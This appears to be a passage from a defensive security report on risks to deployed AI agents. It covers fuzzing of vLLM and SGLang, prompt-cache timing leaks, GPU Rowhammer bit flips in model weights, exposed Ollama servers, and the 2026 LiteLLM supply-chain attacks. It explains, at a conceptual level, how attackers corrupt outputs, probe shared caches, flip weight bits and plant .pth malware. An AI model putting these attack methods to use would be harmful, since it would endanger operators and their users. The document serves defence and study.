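Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

If the original token was among the replay's top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the case as a near-tie. Suppose the replay gives "3" a probability of 48% and "4", the token from the original run, 47%. Δ is then about 0.02, and a tiny rounding difference could have changed the choice. If the probabilities were 96% and 0.01%, Δ would be about 9.2, and rounding would be a poor explanation.

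For some features, GRIEF can also track individual cache blocks and detect a wrongly reused block before any answer changes. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeat runs.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-instruct, a very small model that allows fast testing. They report 15 potential flaws, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVEs. Their breakdown adds up to only 13:

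| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The confirmed flaws add up to 10, so the two missing ones are presumably unconfirmed. By July 2026, the count had risen to 16 flaws and four CVEs, but the number of confirmed flaws was still 10. These later figures come from *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), an article from the University of Maryland, where most of the team works.

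### A slowdown and a crash from valid requests

In the slowdown test on vLLM, eight clients sent ordinary requests while a ninth repeatedly sent an unusual but permitted request, one at a time. Before the ninth client started, the median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and it recovered when the ninth client stopped.

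Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold slowdown, although the two medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the damage because they exclude requests that never received a token. The unusual request made extra work for the one process that drives the engine, and the operating system kept pausing that process. vLLM's own scheduler was paused too, so it couldn't divide time fairly.

A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped this client. The invoice company could instead block request options that its agent never uses. It could also set an alarm on the time to first token, because the error log would stay empty.

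The SGLang crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that let one model serve several specialised uses. The trace had 53 events and combined a nearly full cache, prompts of mixed lengths, simultaneous requests for the plain model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one adapter. SGLang could handle each condition alone, but the combination made the scheduler lose track of which adapters were loaded, and the server stopped. GRIEF found this trace in about two minutes. Finding the cause from the server's logs alone would have been harder, because SGLang kept answering other requests normally between the trigger and the crash.

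### A contaminated answer, as the invoice agent would receive it

Zhao and colleagues switched to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it school arithmetic problems with known answers to see how corrupted state affects an answer. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request timed to trigger a vLLM flaw, with ten trials of each. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then 15 more. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but alongside the trigger it answered 63 every time because it left out the first 24.

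The agent could mishandle the cleaning firm's invoice in the same way. Suppose the invoice lists £1,200 for regular cleaning, twice that for a deep clean, and £600 for supplies, for a correct total of £4,200. A model that dropped the first line would add £2,400 and £600 and call the payment tool to send £3,000 to the right account. Its explanation would be fluent and the tool call well formed. The agent would then record the invoice as paid, and the company would learn of the mistake when the cleaning firm complained.

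The payment system's check against the purchase order would catch this only if it required an exact match, not just a maximum. The orchestrator can also add up the lines in ordinary code instead of leaving the sum to the model, but that would not help if the model misread a line.

The attacker would have little control over the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. The wrong answer depended on the victim's prompt and the timing, so the attacker could not use this flaw to insert an account number. Brachfeld describes a more serious leak, in which one user's private prompt appeared in another's session, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't demonstrate such a leak.

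Another published example is weaker. The correct answer to a problem about chicken feed is 20, and the model reached it even alongside the trigger. It then kept rechecking its answer until its output was cut off. The grading program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, although the model never concluded that. The cut-off might still disrupt an agent, since an incomplete response may contain no tool call.

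### The dispute over what caused it

The contamination flaw is listed as CVE-2026-7141. The public report behind it, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (Zyz3366, 2026), says that vLLM reuses cache blocks without clearing them, so a request can read a previous user's data. It claims the same result in all ten runs, with no special settings.

The record is now labelled "disputed". According to GCVE (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party offered a harmless explanation: vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and a batch of a different shape may run different GPU code, which rounds numbers differently. On this account, no data would pass between users. OSV's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still has the label and scores the flaw at only 2.9.

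The experiment's results are consistent with this explanation. If old data from the trigger request had entered the answer, changing the trigger's text should probably have changed the answer, but it didn't. The two printed answers to the outfit problem also first differ only in wording, with "24 times 2" in one and "24 multiplied by 2" in the other. Rounding can easily change which synonym the model picks, and the model may then have made its arithmetic mistake while continuing from the new wording.

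Answers stayed stable when the victim ran beside an ordinary request, but this is evidence against rounding only if that request produced batches of the same shape as the trigger did. The log-probabilities of "times" and "multiplied" in a clean replay would be better evidence, since a large gap between them would be hard to explain by rounding.

Zhao and colleagues list seven flaws in this class as confirmed, and the dispute concerns one of them. The batch flaw fixed in vLLM 0.27.0 is better evidence that isolation can fail, because its advisory identifies the faulty calculation. For the invoice company, £3,000 is the wrong amount under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. vLLM's VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT setting is meant to keep the output the same whatever else is in the batch. It should prevent rounding differences, but it would not clear another user's data out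 of a cache block.

### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Prefix sharing can reveal information even when every answer is correct. The server responds faster when the beginning of a prompt is already in the cache, so a client who sends a guess and gets a quick reply learns that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent it. In the main tests, one account sent a prompt, and a second account then sent one with the same first 95%. For comparison, the second account also sent entirely new prompts. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind and tested statistically whether providers answered the partly repeated prompts faster. They counted a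 provider as caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

They repeated the test with both accounts held by one user, then by two users in the same organisation, then by strangers. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache between strangers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI shared an embedding model's cache this way but kept its chat model's cache within each organisation, as Anthropic did.

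Stealing a real prompt would be harder than detecting the cache. The attacker's guess has to match the prompt from the first word, so reaching the cleaning firm's details would require knowing the invoice agent's instructions exactly. The guess also enters the cache, so repeating it would be fast whether or not it was right. The attacker may therefore get only one clean measurement, whereas the researchers had 250. Single measurements were informative but unreliable. For the shared caches, client-side timing scored between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

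Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as documenting their caches or no longer sharing them between organisations. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by May 2026 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation.

Fahey investigates whether gateways undo that separation. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, may use its own organisation's credentials for all of its customers. A provider that separates caches by organisation would then treat those customers as one organisation. Any gateway that serves several companies with one provider key could have the same problem. The invoice company avoids it by running its own gateway with its own keys, although its agents can still share a cache.

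### Bit flips in loaded weights

Researchers had already used Rowhammer, which flips bits through rapid, repeated memory access, on ordinary computer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make it work on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They hammered four sections of that memory for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits.

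Changing one bit can be enough because a 16-bit weight uses five of its bits for an exponent, which sets the number's size. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That number then far outweighs the others in the model's calculations.

Lin and colleagues flipped single bits in the weights of five image-recognition models. ResNet50's accuracy on test images fell from 80.26% to 0.08% after one flip and to 0.02% after another. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, though one of the harmful flips needed only eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all accuracy. Two other flips, in bits that barely change a weight, had almost no effect.

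The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim and take turns using it. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory, which let the attacker steer the victim's weights onto a weak spot. If the invoice company's GPU runs only its own engine, a thief would first have to get code onto the server. The study did not test language models, but a similar collapse would probably make the invoice agent produce nonsense, which would stop payments without redirecting them.

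The weights file on disk doesn't change, so its digest still matches. Reloading the model removes the damage until the next flip.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. The A6000 supports it, but systems leave it off by default, and the experiments assumed it was off. Turning it on would have stopped this attack, but it would also have used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. An A100, a data-centre GPU with error correction built into its memory chips, showed no flips, nor did an RTX 3080 laptop card. ECC is not a complete defence, because several flips close together can exceed what it can repair, and researchers have defeated it on ordinary computer memory.

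Newer attacks target page tables, the records that determine which program can use which part of memory. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes GeForge, which produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and used such flips to read and write GPU memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, also uses bit flips to read and write GPU memory. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that GPUBreach can then take over the whole computer, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. The Toronto team told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA indicated that it might update its existing Rowhammer advice.

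This makes a shared GPU more dangerous than the 2025 results suggested. GPUHammer could only wreck a model, but an attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory could change selected weights or read the invoice being processed. The company should turn on ECC and not share its GPU with strangers.

### How often this happens in production

Laboratory results don't show how often these problems occur in real services. GRIEF searches for the rare timing that breaks an engine, so its 15 flaws don't show how often ordinary traffic would trigger them. Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they ran themselves. Lin and colleagues chose the GPU, assumed that its error correction was off, and arranged the memory. The cache audit tested real services and found that caches at seven of 17 providers could leak in late 2024, but it didn't measure whether anyone had stolen prompts.

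Users sometimes run into such faults by accident. In Groq Community's *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer of the hosting company Groq describes sending 300 test requests with a growing number of simultaneous users. The answers were normal with up to four users but filled with strange tokens above that. A reply attributed this to a prefix-caching problem that had since been fixed. The customer had called the output "hallucinations", and other users may likewise blame the model and never report a fault in the engine.

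The invoice company can measure its own rate by logging the exact prompt and output of each payment request, replaying a random sample on an idle engine, and applying GRIEF's near-tie rule to any differences. If 3,000 replays showed no unexplained difference, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. That limit would apply only to the traffic sampled, and an attacker who deliberately timed requests could cause a much higher rate.

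## Dependency scanning, and surveys of what is deployed

Most of the flaws described so far have a CVE, a list of affected versions and a fix. The invoice company can search for them automatically if it knows what is installed on its servers. To do this, it records every package in a standard format, compares the list with published advisories, works out which flaws an attacker could trigger, and updates the affected packages.

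### Listing every package

The company's developers probably chose only a few of these packages. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, found an average of 11.9 entries in the dependency files of open-source language models. An installer reads such a file, looks up the packages each entry needs, then the packages those need, and picks versions that satisfy every requirement. This is called resolving the dependency graph, and it can turn a dozen entries into hundreds of packages.

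The installed packages depend on the machine and the date. A GPU server needs different packages from a developer's laptop, and an installer run next month may pick newer versions. The company should therefore scan the finished container image it deploys as well as the developers' file, which can omit installed packages. A file that names only LangGraph, for example, leaves out langgraph-checkpoint.

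Even in the finished image, some code stays hidden, such as the FFmpeg inside OpenCV and the code SGLang's developers pasted from vLLM. Tools that recognise bundled libraries by their file contents can help find FFmpeg, but they help less with pasted code that someone has since edited.

### Bills of materials for software and for AI

A bill of materials records each component's name and exact version, preferably with its digest and the component that required it. The company should generate one for every image it builds and keep the old ones. When an advisory comes out, staff can search these lists for affected servers, including those that ran a flawed version but have since been upgraded.

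An AI-BOM also covers models, datasets and templates. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX has supported models and datasets since version 1.5, and SPDX since version 3.0. The invoice agent's AI-BOM could contain the following.

| Component | What to record | What the company could find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Python package | Version, digest, the package that required it | Which servers run a flawed version |
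| Model | Repository, revision, digest of every file, parent model | Which agents use a model that its publisher has withdrawn |
| Dataset | Source, version, models trained on it | Which models may have learned from poisoned data |
| Chat or prompt template | Digest, approved text, date of review | Whether someone has edited it since the review |

Scanners can do less with the last three rows than with the first. CVE records mostly describe software, and scanners have no comparable public list of bad models and datasets to check against. Many publishers also don't disclose their training data, so the company would have to leave those entries blank.

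The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell software to draw up a bill of materials from December 2027, covering at least their products' top-level dependencies. A vendor whose product uses vLLM could meet that minimum without listing OpenCV, let alone FFmpeg.

The Act's reporting duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The invoice company doesn't sell software, so it has no duty to report, but it should receive these user notices from its suppliers. The Act exempts volunteers who publish packages outside any commercial activity, so the company may not receive notices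 from them.

### Flaws that no advisory lists yet

The scanner looks up each package and version in one or more advisory databases. Mismatched names and duplicate records cause some errors, as with PyTorch and vLLM, but a greater problem is that many flaws stay unpublished for years. Liu and colleagues collected 890 flaws in packages used by open-source language models. Half of them became public, and so detectable by a scanner, more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version.

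Liu and colleagues compare this with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general, and suggest that AI software gets less scrutiny. Their data only weakly supports this, because three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 flaws. TensorFlow is a machine-learning library, but Django is for building websites and Ansible is for configuring servers. The longer delay may reflect the history of a few large, old packages more than anything about AI.

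Both medians also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. A package released last year can contribute only flaws found within a year, so the data cannot show how long today's flaws will stay hidden.

Shifat and colleagues cite research showing that GitHub's process for reviewing advisories can further delay information that scanners need. The problem is worse with a malicious release, which may do its damage before anyone has written an advisory.

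### Deciding whether a flaw is reachable

A flaw does no harm if nothing runs the flawed code. Reachability tools start from the program's own code and map which functions call which. If no chain of calls leads to the flawed function, the company can usually fix more urgent flaws first. Other tools record which functions run while the program handles test traffic, but they miss code that runs only on unusual inputs, which an attacker may send.

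Mapping is unreliable in Python because a program can choose a function by name while running. Hydra did this with names from a model's file, so a map of NeMo's code might have shown no path from loading a model to running a system command. The maps also tend to stop where Python passes work to a compiled library, as OpenCV does when it uses FFmpeg.

Whether a flaw is reachable also depends on settings. A company whose model reads only text could reasonably postpone the fix for vLLM's video decoder, but it should record the reason and review the decision whenever it changes models, because installing one that accepts video would make the flaw reachable.

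### Updating, when there is an update

Some vulnerabilities have no fix to install. Of the 296 package entries that Shifat and colleagues tabulated from GitHub's advisories, 59 had no fix when they collected the data. The share was about a fifth for Python packages and almost half for Go packages, although there were only 22 Go packages. Without a fix, the company has to switch off the affected feature, block access to it or replace the package.

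When a fix is available, the company should test it, rebuild the image and restart the service. A running program keeps the old code in memory even after the files on disk are replaced. Without a restart, a scan of the files would show the fixed version while the server still ran the flawed one.

In the repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers made half of their security updates within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. These figures understate the delay because they exclude updates that were never made. Only 9 of the 52 repositories had merged any change related to a security flaw.

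Version restrictions in the dependency graph can also block an update. If vLLM needs a package that has a flaw, but accepts only versions older than the fixed one, the company can't simply install the fix. It can wait for a new vLLM release, or override the restriction and test the combination itself.

### What the 75.8% figure counts

Liu and colleagues examined 52 language models on GitHub and found dependency files for 33. Of these, 25 (75.8%) listed at least one vulnerable version of a dependency. The percentage may be slightly off, because elsewhere they report that only 30 repositories had such a file. Vulnerable dependencies could be more or less common in the repositories without one.

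The study counted a dependency as vulnerable if the file allowed any version with a known flaw. By this measure, 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of looser entries, which accept a range of versions, were vulnerable. Liu and colleagues conclude that loose entries increase the risk, but an installer normally picks the newest version in the range. An entry for "version 4.0 or later" would count as vulnerable even if everyone who installed it today got a fixed release. An exact pin to a flawed version, such as StarCoder's pin to transformers 4.28.1, installs that version for everyone who uses the file.

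The repositories are also not production servers. Researchers often publish them so that others can train or try a model, and on average they date from 2021. If the invoice company serves one of these models with vLLM, it installs vLLM's dependencies and may never use the repository's own file. But the files list only direct dependencies, and the company's server could have further flaws in the packages those depend on. Despite its headline figure, the study supports only the narrower conclusion that model publishers often leave old version requirements in place.

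### Pinning by hash and waiting before installing

An exact pin makes the installer choose the same version every time. Pinning by hash also makes it check the package's contents. The developers resolve the whole dependency graph once and save the digest of every package, including transitive dependencies, in a lock file. Python's installer, pip, can then refuse any file whose digest isn't in the lock file. This stops an attacker who replaces a package on the company's internal mirror after the developers create the lock file, but it doesn't help if the package was already malicious by then.

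A minimum release age reduces that risk. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as seven days, which gives other people time to notice malware. Even a one-day wait would have skipped the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which were live for about 40 minutes.

Malware could be discovered even if everyone waited to install new releases, because security companies examine new packages automatically without needing customers to install them first, and maintainers may notice a release they didn't make. Malware that stays dormant for a month would still get through.

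Waiting is risky when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so the company needs an exception for security fixes. Before using the exception, someone should check that a published advisory names that exact version as the fix, since an attacker could write "urgent security update" in the notes of a malicious release.

Pins also need updating. If the company pins everything and never revisits the list, its software will gradually accumulate known flaws, much as the model repositories did. The company could let a tool propose new versions every week, then apply the seven-day wait, run its tests, and save a new set of hashes.

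### The chance that at least one package goes bad

Suppose the invoice agent's stack contains 200 packages, and each has a 0.1% chance that an attacker will take it over this year. The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The chance that at least one package falls is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The formula assumes that packages are compromised independently, but one team may maintain many packages through one account. Suppose that 20 teams maintain ten packages each, and an attacker who gets into a team's account compromises all ten. Each package still has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, but the chance that at least one is compromised drops to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The company would still average 0.2 compromised packages a year, because attacks would succeed less often but compromise ten packages each time.

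The result also depends heavily on the 0.1% rate. With the OpenSSF panel's figure of 3,000 dependencies, the same formula gives a 95% chance of at least one compromised package a year, and the average company would have three a year. Either 0.1% is too high for a typical package, or companies fail to notice most of these attacks.

A compromised package does no damage unless the company installs it. If a malicious release is available for 40 minutes and the company installs new versions once a month at a random time, the chance of installing that release is less than 0.1%. A build server that fetches the newest versions every half hour would be certain to install it. Pinning and a minimum release age reduce the 18% mainly by preventing the company from installing a package in the hours when it is most dangerous.

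### How far one flaw can spread

Packages also share dependencies, so one flaw can reach many programs. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and traced 180 known flaws through them. They counted the packages affected at each layer, starting with those nearest the flaw.

| Layer | Average packages affected | Median | Maximum |
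|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few packages have huge numbers of dependents. One deserialization flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, reached 1,336 packages. But about 85% of the packages in the map depended on at most one other package in it.

Hu and colleagues point out that a package is at risk only if it calls the flawed function. They did not test for this, so their counts show only where a flaw could matter. They also took 148 of the 180 flaws from huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the results partly reflect where those people chose to look.

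The invoice company should watch the packages that many of its other packages depend on. A flaw in the transformers package could affect the engine, the orchestrator and the memory service together, and the company might need three separate updates to remove it.

### Counting servers on the open internet

Repository studies can't show what companies are running. Internet surveys come closer, but they cover only servers that strangers can reach. A scanner connects to internet addresses and tries to identify the software at each one from the reply. Ollama is easy to identify because its main page returns the words "Ollama is running". Other engines are harder because many offer the same interface on the same few ports. Help Net Security's *AIMap* (2026) describes a scanner that handles this by first trying URLs specific to each program, though it still has no dedicated test for Triton.

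The largest published study of Ollama is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet. It found 175,108 hosts reachable from the internet, in 130 countries. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so someone had changed a setting on each host. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that just over 30% of the hosts were in China.

But 175,108 is the cumulative total for 293 days of scanning. The project saw 36% of the hosts, about 63,000, only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Over half of the hosts were on the kind of network that serves homes, where a provider may change a customer's address. If a scanner identified computers by address, a computer whose address changed weekly could count as 42 hosts over the study.

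Counts taken at a single point in time are much lower. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports about 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. longform.social gives 25,000 to 30,000 for 11 May, after comparing Shodan with Censys. Neither source is strong, but their counts agree and are close to SentinelLABS's core of 23,000. Cyera's figure of about 300,000, quoted earlier for the Ollama memory leak, is roughly ten times higher. An estimate of how many servers an attacker could reach today should start from the lower counts.

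Decoys could inflate even the persistent core, because a good decoy stays online and answers requests like a real server. SentinelLABS doesn't describe removing them. The security company Intruder tested Ollama servers more directly by sending the prompt "Hello" to those with a model connected. A reply is better evidence of a working server than a line of text on its main page, although some decoys would reply too.

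SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which it treats as a sign that the servers can run code and use outside systems. That probably overstates the danger, because a tool call has no effect without an orchestrator, and the scan could not detect whether a host had one.

### How many servers require a login

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% of them, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate.

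The 2% figure depends on how AIMap tests for protection. AIMap requests a server's list of models and records the server as open if it returns the list, or as protected if it replies with an error code for missing credentials. A website with its own login page may do neither and instead return an ordinary page containing a login form. A survey that looks only for HTTP authentication would count that site as unprotected, so the true share of protected servers could be higher.

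AIMap's method can also make servers look safer than they are, because it can't yet detect partial protection. It would record a vLLM server with an API key as protected, even though the key covers only some endpoints.

Intruder started from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. According to its team's article in The Hacker News, *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the logs led to just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. This method finds servers with domain names, which more often belong to organisations, and misses most home computers. It could also count one server several times if several names point to it.

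Intruder found that many projects ship with authentication switched off, and identified more than 90 exposed agent platforms in sectors such as government and finance. One ran Flowise, which hid its stored passwords and keys from visitors but still let them use the connected tools. An exposed invoice agent with the same weakness could let a stranger make a payment without seeing the payment credential.

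### Old versions on exposed servers

Censys published a broader count in October 2026. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July, up 63% in nine months. More than 40% of them ran n8n, a program that automates office work and can connect AI models to other systems. n8n stores the credentials for those systems, as the invoice agent's orchestrator does.

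Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The share of all servers would be 68% if every server with a hidden version were safe and 79% if they were all vulnerable, so the missing versions make little difference. Running a vulnerable version doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw on that server or had already done so. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the oldest software versions in the Censys data had barely declined.

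Even one company's counts can change with its method. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on a preview of the same study, said Censys had found 183,000 addresses with AI services in October 2025, but the final report gave 164,088 servers for that month, about a tenth fewer. Both versions show growth of a little over 60%, so the trend looks more reliable than the totals.

Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell related products or services. Censys sells tools for finding exposed servers, Intruder sells security scanning, and Mysterium sells private network connections. This gives them a reason to lead with their largest figure, such as a total for 293 days, though the figures may still be accurate. Surveys that state their dates and tests deserve more trust because others can repeat them.

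None of these surveys can show what share of payment agents is at risk, because they cover only exposed servers and nobody knows how many AI servers sit behind company firewalls. If the invoice company keeps its engine on a private network, the surveys would not include it, and most outsiders looking for a target would not find it either.

### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers target exposed servers even when the software has no flaw. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The attackers looked for Ollama servers without a login and for other open model servers. A marketplace resold access to AI models at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The attackers found targets through Shodan and Censys, and began their attempts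 within hours of a server appearing in the results. A company that exposed its engine by mistake could therefore have intruders within a day, even if its dependency scan was clean.

Defenders can also have little time to respond once a flaw is published, a week at most for the newer Langflow flaws. LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into the gateway's database queries without logging in. Censys (2026) reports that attackers are exploiting it, that CISA has added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers rose by 97% in nine months.

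CISA's listing confirms that attacks have happened, but not how soon after the advisory they began. Attacks may also have begun before the first recorded one, since a careful attacker might go straight to a chosen company and never touch a decoy. Operators should therefore treat the measured delays as the most time they might have before attacks begin.

The median update cycle among the model repositories, 11 days, is too slow for a gateway that strangers can reach. The invoice company could set a one-day limit for flaws that are on CISA's list or can be exploited without a login, a seven-day limit for other reachable flaws, and a monthly round for the rest. If it can't meet the one-day limit, it should disconnect the gateway until the fix is in place, even though this delays the cleaning firm's invoice.

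## Two compromised releases of LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, the invoice company's gateway, on 24 March and again on 21 October 2026. The second attack succeeded even though LiteLLM's developers had rebuilt their release process after the first. Earlier attacks had reached AI software in similar ways. In December 2022, a malicious package was installed with PyTorch's nightly builds, and in December 2024, attackers used Ultralytics' build system to publish versions of its image-recognition library that mined cryptocurrency.

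### Why attackers want a gateway

Malicious code in a gateway can collect the keys for every model provider at once. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), point out that the attacker then doesn't need to break into the providers themselves. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security. Some of those downloads go to companies that never chose LiteLLM, because agent frameworks can install it as a transitive dependency.

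This may not be why the March attackers reached LiteLLM. Trend Micro concludes that their campaign spread to LiteLLM through tools that developers use, and did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The October malware is better evidence that attackers want gateways, because it tried to read the providers' keys from LiteLLM's database.

### March: the scanner in the build pipeline

Trivy is an Aqua Security scanner that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each release.

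A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy first. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua told Help Net Security that an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials during that time. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

The attackers also redirected projects that had asked for older versions. Many projects run Trivy through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub's build service, and select a version by its tag, a label that anyone with enough access to the repository can move. They poisoned 75 of trivy-action's 76 tags, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A project that had pinned an old tag could still get the malicious release. Pinning to the hash of a specific commit would have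 prevented this.

LiteLLM's developers hadn't pinned Trivy at all. Dholakia and Jaff name two further causes: every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries, which distribute software as ready-to-run container images. The malicious scanner could read those credentials when the pipeline ran it to check LiteLLM for flaws. If the scan had run in a separate environment, the scanner would have had no publishing credentials to steal.

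This was Dholakia and Jaff's understanding three days after the attack. According to BoostSecurity, Rami McCarthy, a researcher at Wiz, also connected LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack and identified Dholakia's GitHub account as the point from which the attackers moved on. LiteLLM's developers found no malicious code in the project's main branch. The attackers had apparently skipped the pipeline and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI.

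### Why version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), this code ran when a program imported the file. A program that used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models might never have imported that file.

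Version 1.82.8 added a second file, with a name ending in .pth. Python reads such files every time it starts, mainly to locate packages, but it also executes certain lines in them. The malware therefore ran whenever anyone started a Python program in that installation, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. If the invoice company had installed 1.82.8 in the same Python installation as its orchestrator, restarting the orchestrator would have run the malware.

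This file also led to the attack's discovery. The malware started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, traced his machine's crash to the file and published his findings. Version 1.82.7 had no such file, so it might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had been the only compromised release.

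PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the quarantine covered every version of LiteLLM, so for a time nobody could install even a safe one. PyPI had deleted the malicious releases by 16:00 UTC, and the developers asked everyone who had installed LiteLLM before then without pinning a version to check their machines.

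One suggested check was to use pip to find the installed version of LiteLLM. But pip is a Python program, so running it on a machine with 1.82.8 would have started the malware again. LiteLLM also gave a safer command that searches the disk for the .pth file without starting Python.

### Who escaped in March, and who didn't

The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build installs exact versions from a fixed list and doesn't take LiteLLM itself from PyPI. It also didn't affect people who had pinned an older version or installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub. It reached people who ran the installer without specifying a version, and people whose other packages listed LiteLLM as a dependency without specifying one.

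The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give remote access to servers) and environment variables. It sent them to a domain that included LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project. For the invoice company, the stolen data would have included the gateway's provider keys.

Most of what is known about the victims comes from data that surfaced later. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. SOCRadar (2026) reports more than 2,500, and about 434,000 files from automated build systems. The three totals are so close that they may all come from the same archive, in which case they don't confirm one another.

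A company's domain in the archive also doesn't show that the attackers entered its network. The file could have come from a contractor's laptop, or contained a key that had already expired. The large number of build files suggests that build servers were a major source of the stolen data. This is plausible because many build servers install packages afresh for every build, which made them more likely to install packages during those 40 minutes.

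### The hardening between March and October

LiteLLM's developers paused releases, replaced their credentials, and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. On 30 March they published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that addressed each cause Dholakia and Jaff had identified.

They planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. They also began pinning pipeline tools by hash and planned to wait before adopting new package versions.

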